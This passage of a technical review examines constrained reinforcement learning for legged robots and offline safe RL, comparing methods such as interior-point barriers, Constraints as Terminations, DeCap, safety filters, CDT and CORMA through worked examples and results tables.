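| Body at the wrong height or too tilted | Probability | 0.025 | 0.009 | – |
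| Foot up or down at the wrong time | Probability | 0.25 | 0.16 | – |
| Body motion that nobody commanded | Average | 0.35 | 0.32 | – |
| Foot slip (m/s) | Average | 0.2 | 0.15 | – |
| Foot clearance at mid-step (m) | Average | at least 0.07 | 0.11 | – |
| Foot height (m) | Average | 0.11 | 0.09 | – |
| Left-right asymmetry | Average | 0.1 | 0.07 | – |

Each of the three joint costs is the share of joints out of range, averaged over time. Raibo has 12 joints, so if one knee exceeded its torque limit 30% of the time, the cost would be only $0.3/12=0.025$, which satisfies the constraint. The constraint could therefore let one motor wear out even though it protects the motors as a group.

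As in any CMDP, both types of constraint limit averages, so a robot that always overloads its motors on stairs can still meet the limits if it rarely climbs them.

### How the limits enter the policy update

The method builds on interior-point policy optimisation, which adds a logarithmic barrier for each constraint to the reward:

$$\max_\pi\;J_R(\pi)+\frac1b\sum_k\log\big(d_k-J_{C_k}(\pi)\big).$$

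The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a cost approaches its limit. The setting $b$, which Kim and colleagues fixed at 100, determines how close the cost can get to its limit before the barrier has much effect. Because $J_{C_k}$ is a discounted total, the limits in the table must first be converted to discounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.025 per step becomes $0.025/(1-0.99)=2.5$.

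Near the current policy, the barrier acts like a Lagrange multiplier of $1/\big(b(d_k-J_{C_k})\big)$, where $d_k-J_{C_k}$ is the room left below the limit. With $b = 100$, the multiplier is 0.01 when there is 1 unit of room and 1 when there is 0.01. Because the multiplier depends only on the room left, it avoids the overshoot of primal-dual training. A constraint with plenty of room has almost no effect, so engineers can leave it on for robots that don't need it.

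Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Simulated robots walk with the current policy, and the algorithm records the reward and every cost.
2. The algorithm uses a safety critic to find which actions cost more than usual.
3. The algorithm temporarily raises any limit that the policy is breaking.
4. It updates the policy using the reward and the barriers, and checks that the new policy stays within the current limits and the trust region.

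Training a separate critic for each constraint would take a lot of computation, so Kim and colleagues used a single network with one output per constraint. In a test with ten constraints, the shared network had 0.1 million parameters and took 0.23 seconds per update, compared with 1 million parameters and 0.56 seconds for ten separate networks. Its average prediction error was 8% higher than that of the separate networks, but policies trained with either setup earned similar rewards. Ten smaller networks with 0.1 million parameters in total had a 23% higher error than the ten full-sized ones.

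### Starting outside the limits

A newly initialised policy breaks many limits, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. The third step solves this by setting each limit for the round to

$$\max\big(d_k,\;J_{C_k}(\pi)+\alpha d_k\big),$$

with $\alpha=0.02$. If the limit is 2.5 and the current cost is 10, the temporary limit is 10.05. Once the cost falls to 9, the temporary limit falls to 9.05, and so on down to 2.5.

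Kim and colleagues do not spell out one side effect of the formula. During a serious breach, the cost is always $\alpha d_k$ below the temporary limit, or 0.05 in this example, so the multiplier starts every update at $1/(100\times0.05)=0.2$ whether the cost is 10 or 3. Until the policy meets its limit, the method therefore works much like a fixed penalty, and the cost can stay too high.

The paper's tests fit this analysis. Raising either $b$ or $\alpha$ tenfold cuts the multiplier during a breach to a tenth of its value. With either change, uncommanded body motion settled at about 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. Lowering $b$ tenfold reduced the motion to 0.24, but the robot followed its speed commands less accurately. Kim and colleagues used one pair of settings for every robot, and that pair worked in all their main experiments.

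### Seven simulated robots and a 25-minute walk

The seven simulated robots, six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas, had masses from 11 to 135 kg. All of them met all eleven limits, some narrowly. Anymal C, a quadruped in the 50 kg class, had a joint-speed cost of 0.021 against a limit of 0.025.

For the physical tests, the researchers trained a second policy to imitate the first. The first policy used information available only in simulation, such as the friction of the ground, while the second had to infer it from the robot's sensors. The constraints applied only to the first policy's training, so the second was not directly trained to satisfy them.

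Even so, Raibo met the three joint limits during about 25 minutes of outdoor walking. If the log has one reading per joint for each of the policy's 100 decisions per second, the torque cost of 0.002 still means about 3,600 readings were above the limit. The researchers checked only the limits the robot's sensors could measure directly, so the test doesn't show how often the body hit something or the feet slipped. The outdoor routes also differed from the simulated terrain, so the table's two columns are only roughly comparable.

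The robot remained agile, running at 2 metres per second on grass and climbing a slippery slope of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second, roughly twice as fast as in an earlier study.

### How much tuning the constraints saved

Kim and colleagues compared penalties with constraints on a simple task. A simulated robot had learned to move forward, but its body often hit the ground, its feet slipped and it did not trot. Fixing all three faults with penalties took nine rounds of training, because a weight that was too small had no effect and one that was too large spoiled the walking. Adding a penalty for the wrong gait also made the slipping slightly worse. With constraints, it took three rounds, one for each fault, and the final robot earned a slightly higher speed reward (0.92 against 0.87).

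This comparison is only an illustration. The method's inventors did the tuning themselves and changed the penalty weights by factors of 10 or 100 at a time. A more experienced engineer might have needed fewer rounds.

Kim and colleagues took a twelve-term reward carefully tuned for Raibo and used it to train Anymal C, which is twice as heavy. Anymal C walked badly and held its legs in unnatural positions. When they trained with constraints, the settings transferred well, and they had to adjust only one of the three reward weights across all seven robots.

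The researchers still had to choose the limits. They set the limits on slipping and uncommanded motion after looking at training logs, and chose the range of Atlas's hip joints by watching online videos of the robot. This takes work, but it is easier than choosing penalty weights because the limits have physical units.

The constrained policy initially performed worse than the reward-only policy, mostly because of its reward rather than its eleven limits. Raibo's error in following speed commands was 0.498 with the constrained policy and 0.359 with the reward-only policy, but the two methods scored these errors differently. When Kim and colleagues gave the constrained policy the same type of scoring and adjusted the reward weights, its error fell to 0.367 and its top speed was similar.

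### Cutting off future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, use a simpler method called Constraints as Terminations. When the robot breaks a limit, the algorithm treats the run as if it had some probability $\delta$ of ending there. The robot keeps walking, but all reward from that moment on counts for only $1-\delta$ of its usual value. The probability is

$$\delta=\max_i\;p_i\,\min\Big(1,\;\frac{\text{excess over limit }i}{\text{largest recent excess over limit }i}\Big).$$

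For hard constraints, such as keeping the knees off the ground, $p_i$ is 1. For soft constraints, such as torque limits, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can experiment early on. The denominator also adapts, because it tracks the largest recent excess. If that is 5 newton metres late in training, an excess of 1 newton metre gives a probability of $0.25\times0.2=0.05$. Once the robot has learned to avoid larger excesses and the largest has fallen to 1 newton metre, the same excess gives 0.25.

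Like Objective Suppression, this method multiplies the reward by a factor instead of subtracting a penalty. Suppose pushing off hard leads to a future reward of 100 but overloads a knee for one step, while pushing off gently leads to 90 without overloading it. The table compares the scores, assuming the overload is as large as any recent one. For Objective Suppression, it uses a suppression strength of 3 and a risk weight of 1.

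| Action | Terminations, early in training | Terminations, late in training | Objective Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Hard push, certain overload | 95 | 75 | 4 |
| Hard push, 10% chance of overload | 99.5 | 97.5 | 74 |

With terminations, the robot first learns to push hard. It later learns to push gently if a hard push is certain to cause an overload, but it still pushes hard if the chance is 10%. With Objective Suppression, the robot avoids the hard push in both cases, although a lower suppression strength would narrow the difference.

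A termination reduces only the reward that comes after a breach. If the knee overload came 100 steps after the push, with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would already have earned about 63 of the 100 units and would lose only 9. Objective Suppression shrinks the action's whole reward value, including reward earned before the breach. It also needs a safety critic to predict danger, whereas terminations need only the ordinary reward critic, which learns that actions leading to a breach are worth less.

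Taking the largest probability avoids the double counting that occurs in Objective Suppression when two constraints cover the same danger. But if a robot is breaking its torque limit badly and its speed limit slightly, reducing the speed brings no benefit until the torque improves.

As with Objective Suppression, the training objective does not include a permitted rate of breaches, and rewards must be positive. *SoloParkour* (2024), a follow-up that uses the same objective, adds a bonus of 0.5 at every step and raises any negative total to zero.

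### Safety and success on an obstacle course

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light quadruped, with more than 60 constraint terms. In simulation on flat ground, the robot exceeded its torque limit in at least one joint 0.5% of the time. When trained with a competing method that used a separate penalty for each group of constraints, it did so 8% of the time and earned 13% less reward. The robot learned nothing when every constraint was treated as hard, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit and so never receives reward.

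The physical robot then attempted stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. Each version made 160 attempts.

| Version | Success | Time with a joint over its torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for following speed commands | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Following speed commands as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Posture and gait limits on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

In the second version, failing to follow a command also cut off future reward, which made the robot take more risks. The two versions differed most on stairs the robot had to climb sideways. The first often would not climb them. It succeeded 42.5% of the time and exceeded torque limits 0.3% of the time, compared with 85% and 1.8% for the second.

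The third version shows that extra constraints can make a robot less safe. The first two versions dropped the posture and gait limits on rough ground, but the third had to keep its body level even while climbing onto a platform. Staying level conflicts with climbing, and the third version failed more often and overloaded its joints more.

The matching 0.5% figures from simulation and the real course provide little evidence about transfer, because the simulated test used different policies on flat ground. Motion-capture cameras around the course also gave the real robot unusually good information about the obstacles.

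### What has improved since

Recent work models robots' physical limits more accurately. *MUJICA* (2026), a controller for a robot with wheels on its legs, uses a torque limit that falls as motor speed rises, because the motors can produce less torque at high speed. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a limit on foot impacts, because a hard step could send a robot dangerously high in the Moon's weak gravity.

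*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) used soft constraints to reduce the time its robot spent with excessive knee torque from 13.92% to 0.006%. The robot still exceeded its body-speed limit 11.66% of the time on the easiest terrain and 15.14% on the hardest.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) adapts terminations for humanoid robots. Its method, DeCap, sets tight limits on the arms, which should stay steady, and loose limits on the legs, which must react to the ground. The termination probability also starts to rise at 70% of a limit, so the robot learns to stay well below the limit. The table gives simulated results, including how often the upper body broke its limit on sudden changes of command.

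| Method | Steps with a breach | Speed error (m/s) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak smoothness penalty | 6.20% | 0.28 | 39.02 |
| Stronger smoothness penalties | 0.18% | 0.30 | 36.02 |
| Constraints as Terminations | 1.43% | 0.29 | 34.17 |
| DeCap | 0.12% | 0.30 | 35.00 |
| DeCap with a steeper penalty | 0.03% | 0.35 | 34.95 |

DeCap earned 10% less task reward than the policy with the weak penalty. Making the penalty steeper reduced breaches further but increased the speed error by 17%. The policy with well-tuned smoothness penalties and no constraints came close to DeCap. The comparison with ordinary terminations is less fair, because the policy with those terminations also trained with the loose leg limits on its arms.

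On a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, DeCap cut the average acceleration of the upper-body joints by 54% compared with either of the two baselines. With DeCap, the robot also carried a 1.2 kg weight without help, while an operator had to intervene with the baseline. These tests measured how smoothly the robot moved, but not how often it broke its limits.

### When the real robot breaks limits that the simulated one kept

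Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) test transfer more directly in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. They used Constraints as Terminations to train a walking policy for the Unitree H1, a larger humanoid, then counted violations in simulation and on the robot. Pierre-Alexandre Leziart co-wrote both this paper and the original one, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the results.

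| Violations per second | Simulation | Real robot | Real robot with safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 3.14 | 8.97 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Joint angle | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Total | 3.14 | 10.04 | 0.80 |

Torque violations nearly tripled on the real robot, even though the policy had trained with torque limits. One likely cause is that the manufacturer's description of the robot gave a mass that was off by more than 8 kg, or over 10%, which the researchers could only partly correct before training. The policy had not trained with joint-speed limits, so the speed violations are not evidence that its training failed.

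Raibo's torque cost also rose outdoors, from 0.001 to 0.002, but stayed far below its limit of 0.025. A margin that large leaves room for errors in the simulator, but a policy that already exceeds its limits in simulation will probably exceed them more often on the real robot.

The safety filter in the last column corrects the robot's torques without changing the policy. It runs 400 times a second, taking the torques the policy would produce and using a model of the robot to find the closest ones that should stay within every limit. It also estimates unexpected forces to compensate for some of the model's errors. An engineer can change the filter's limits without retraining the policy. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) offers similar flexibility by allowing different limits in training and deployment.

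Muraccioli and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials per controller to test how the filter affects walking. At high commanded speeds, the filter raised the median time to failure from 2.59 to 3.10 seconds. But this test counted violating a joint or collision limit as a failure, and without that rule the unfiltered robot lasted about as long as the filtered one. All of the filtered runs ended in falls. The filter kept the joints within their limits but did not help the robot stay upright.

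On uneven ground, the median times were 10 to 11 seconds with or without the filter. The limits sometimes conflicted there, so no set of torques could satisfy them all. The controller then either damped the joints or went back to the policy's own torques, capped at the motors' maximum.

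## Learning several constraints from recorded data

Most of the policies described so far learned by making mistakes in a simulator. Without a realistic simulator, a policy has to make its mistakes in the real world, where they may be unacceptable. For example, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that trial and error could harm patients in health care, damage expensive equipment in industrial control, and endanger road users in driving.

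Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, such as logs of human driving. Each recorded trip contains the states, actions, rewards and costs. The policy doesn't act during training, so it can't break any limits until someone deploys it.

### Judging actions that nobody recorded

If every recorded driver slows down before a certain bend, a critic trained on these recordings can only guess the value of taking it at full speed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the car would try the action and the result would be used to correct the guess. In offline learning, a value that is far too high stays too high, and a policy trained to maximize value will tend to choose that action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the core danger of offline learning.

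*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that the recorded actions averaged about 60% to 80% of the maximum size. The actions with the highest estimated value, however, almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range, which in a car could mean full throttle.

Errors in predicted costs can also make an unsafe policy appear safe. If a critic underestimates every cost by 3 units, a policy with a true cost of 12 appears to meet a limit of 10. By contrast, overestimating the reward of every action by 5 units doesn't change which action is best. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods based on predicted costs were sometimes too risky and sometimes too cautious.

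A simpler approach is to imitate only the recorded trips that stayed within the limit. In the same benchmark, this approach met most of the limits but earned less reward. The limit also can't be changed after training, because a different limit would require a different selection of trips.

### Giving the policy a budget

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CDT, a method that gives the policy the cost limit as an input. CDT labels each step of a recorded trip with the reward and cost still to come. A transformer neural network learns to predict the recorded action from these two numbers and the recent history.

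After training, an operator enters a target reward and a cost budget, such as 80 and 10. If the first step has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the inputs for the next step become 78 and 9.

The reward target and the cost budget may be incompatible. If the best recorded trip within a budget of 10 earned 80, a target of 100 could lead the policy to exceed the budget. CDT therefore adds copies of the best safe trips to the training data, labelled with higher rewards than they earned. This teaches the policy to fall short of the reward target rather than exceed the budget. In tests, removing these copies raised the average cost from 0.72 to 1.54 times the budget.

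CDT stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks in the original tests and earned 17% more reward than a policy trained to imitate only safe trajectories. Each task had a single cost, even when that cost covered both crossing a boundary and speeding. In the larger benchmark, CDT's average cost was 1% over the limit on one group of robot tasks and 8% over on another, but 41% under it in a driving simulator.

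### Two budgets and the missing trips

If each budget has ten possible levels, there are 10 settings for one constraint, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. A thousand recorded trips would provide an average of 100 examples per setting with one constraint, but only one example per setting with three. Some settings will have no examples, especially when the constraints conflict.

Suppose every recorded trip passes two parked vans. Cautious drivers wait 25 seconds behind each van, while hasty drivers swing around it, spending 4 seconds over the lane line. Each cautious trip therefore includes 50 seconds of waiting and no time over the line, and each hasty trip includes no waiting and 8 seconds over the line.

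An operator now allows 30 seconds of waiting and 5 seconds over the line. No recorded trip meets both limits, but a car would meet them by waiting behind one van and passing the other. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this stitching, because the policy combines parts of different recordings.

If the operator tightened the budgets to 20 seconds of waiting and 2 seconds over the line, no combination of these manoeuvres would meet both. No trip in the data matches either pair of budgets, so the policy has to infer which pair is achievable.

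### How CORMA chooses a reward target

*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem when there are several constraints. It uses a standard CMDP with a separate budget for the expected total of each cost. The policy learns only from recorded data, and the operator can choose the budgets after training.

CORMA calculates its own reward target at every step:

1. A separate network for each constraint, called an expert, predicts the reward still to come. Its inputs are the recent history and the remaining budget for that constraint. The prediction has a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, which is larger when the expert is less certain.
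2. Another network, the router, gives each expert a weight $\alpha_i$ based on the current state and the share of each budget that remains. The weights sum to 1.
3. CORMA combines the predictions and draws a reward target from the result.
4. A network called the action decoder chooses an action based on this target, all the remaining budgets and the recent history.

The combined prediction has the mean

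$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\alpha_i/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose the collision expert predicts a reward of 60 with a variance of 25, and the lane expert predicts 90 with a variance of 100. With equal weights, the target is 66 on average, closer to the more certain prediction. If the router gives the collision expert a weight of 0.9, the target falls to about 61. Both targets are higher than the collision expert's prediction, so combining the experts does not always protect the tightest budget.

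The experts and the action decoder use Mamba, a type of network that updates a running summary as it reads a sequence. A transformer instead compares each item with the earlier ones. With a history of 50 steps, going from one constraint to three increases the number of items from about 200 to 300, which multiplies a transformer's comparisons by 2.25. CORMA took 5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 8 for CDT.

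Training has three stages. The action decoder first learns to imitate the recorded actions. Each expert then trains on roughly a tenth of the trips, chosen by taking the half with the lowest cost for its constraint and keeping the fifth of those with the highest rewards. Finally, the router learns to combine the experts so that their joint prediction matches the recorded rewards. Training all the parts together instead raised the average cost on four tasks to 2.48 times the budget.

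None of these stages directly penalises a breach. Each expert is also trained only on trips from the half with lower costs for its own constraint, so a generous budget may lie outside its training data.

### Results with budgets from the data

The experiments used simulated balls, cars, drones and point robots. The constraints were of the same kinds as in the Gradient Shaping tests, but only the three-constraint tasks included a minimum speed. The recordings came from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, who collected them by training other policies in simulators under many cost limits. A company's logs of careful drivers would probably contain fewer breaches and less variety.

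Ni and colleagues tested six tasks, each with five combinations of budgets that appeared in the data. The table shows how often each method met every budget, and its average reward, normalized by the lowest and highest rewards in the data.

| Method | Two constraints | Three constraints | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 81.4 |
| CORMA with a transformer as action decoder | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 79.9 |
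| CCAC | 15 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 79.2 |
| CAPS | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 74.1 |
| CDT with several budgets | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 77.3 |

CCAC gives the budgets as inputs to both the policy and its critics, while CAPS switches between policies trained for different trade-offs. Both matched CORMA's safety record with two constraints, so CORMA's advantage is clearest with three. In the paper's main comparison, three baselines with Lagrange multipliers exceeded at least one budget on every three-constraint task.

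The separate experts appear to matter. Replacing them with a single network that handled all the budgets led to violations on all ten tasks in the main comparison. Removing the experts altogether gave less consistent results. The average cost on three of the tasks rose to 1.16 times the budget in the main comparison, but was 0.94 times the budget in a separate test on the same three tasks, apparently also without experts.

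The comparison may also favour Mamba. Ni and colleagues chose a history of 50 steps, which gave the Mamba decoder its lowest cost. A transformer decoder did best with 30 steps, where its cost was 1.15 times the budget, compared with 1.93 times at 50 steps. The paper does not specify the history length for its transformer baselines.

Some violations don't appear in the summary results. There, CORMA's average cost on Car-Circle with three constraints is 0.97 times the budget. In the detailed results, the average reward is the same, but the average cost is 1.004 times the budget, and two of the five combinations are 9% over budget. The tables also omit the variation between episodes, so an average of 0.97 could include many episodes over budget.

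### Which changes CORMA can handle

An operator can change CORMA's budgets without retraining, but not its set of constraints. The number of constraints is fixed during training, and each has its own expert. Adding a limit on harsh braking, for example, would require recorded braking costs, a new expert, and a retrained router and action decoder.

The paper's main test of new budgets used nine tasks with three constraints each and changed the budgets by up to 5%, measured as a root-mean-square average. If all three budgets were 20, a 5% change could set each to 19 or 21, or set one to about 18.3 or 21.7 and leave the other two at 20.

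| Method | Tasks with every budget met | Average cost relative to budget | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 82.4 |
| CORMA with a transformer as action decoder | 3 of 9 | 1.20 | 81.9 |
| CORMA without experts | 2 of 9 | 1.48 | 82.1 |
| CDT with several budgets | 0 of 9 | 1.85 | 85.2 |

A policy that ignored such small changes could still pass the test. If its cost was 0.92 times the old budget, tightening the budget by 5% would raise the ratio only to 0.97. The test shows that small changes did not disrupt CORMA, but it does not show that CORMA can follow large ones.

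The baselines' results are harder to explain. On Car-Goal, CDT's cost was 1.22 times the budget in the main comparison and 2.50 times in this test. Changes this small would raise the ratio by at most about 10% if the car behaved exactly as before. Either CDT responded very badly to the changes or the two tests differed in some other way.

Ni and colleagues also tried larger changes with a drone that had three constraints. CORMA stayed within its budgets even under changes of 10% to 15%, which they call severe. A 15% change could lower three budgets of 20 to 17 each. Halving the collision budget in heavy rain would be far outside this range, unless the recordings already covered that combination.

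The stitching test is harder because the researchers removed every trip that met all the target budgets at once, so the policy had no complete example to copy. CORMA still met every budget on all 12 tasks, with costs between 0.93 and 0.98 times the budget. The version with a transformer decoder met every budget on 5 tasks and CDT on 1, although all three earned almost the same average reward. This is good evidence that CORMA can combine behaviour from different recordings, at least in these simulators.

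The paper also proves a bound on how far CORMA's costs can differ from those of an ideal policy that meets the budgets. The bound depends on several differences between the two policies that the researchers did not measure, and it grows roughly with the square of the trip's length. If the reward and cost inputs differed by 0.001 per step and everything else matched, the bound for a 300-step trip with a maximum cost of 1 per step would be about 90, which would guarantee very little for a budget of 20.

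### What an adjustable budget offers

Changing the suppression strength κ requires retraining. If the budget can be adjusted without retraining, an operator could allow less time over the lane line in heavy traffic and more on an empty road. Separate budgets also let the operator tighten one limit without tightening the others, and the operator can measure how much each setting reduces the reward using a single policy.

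But the budget is only an input, and the policy may exceed it. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) gave CDT cost targets as low as a fifth of the real budget. On eight tasks, CDT exceeded the real budget at every setting. *GAS* (2026) reports that on complex tasks CDT exceeded tight limits and became too cautious as the limits loosened.

Luck in the recordings can also mislead the policy. Suppose 100 drivers overtook on a blind bend, and 90 arrived early while 10 crashed. If an operator requests a fast trip with no collisions, the 90 successful trips match the request, but all of them include the dangerous manoeuvre. A policy that imitates them will crash about 10% of the time. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) discusses this weakness of policies that imitate trips with a chosen outcome. CORMA's experts could have the same weakness, because they learn from trips with low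 costs and high rewards.

A budget for the whole trip also doesn't limit the risk in each state. The policy may behave unpredictably once it exceeds the budget, because the remaining cost in a recorded trip is never negative, so the policy was never trained on a negative remaining budget.

Better training data can help. Haroon and Fleming select safer trips for training and use 200 labelled trips to check the selection. With their settings, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the trips are unsafe. It certified selections on 4 of 15 tasks. Retraining CDT on a certified selection made it safe, which lowering its cost target had not done. The certificate applies to the training data and not to the policy, so an operator would still have to measure the policy's costs at each budget setting by running it in a simulator or under supervision.
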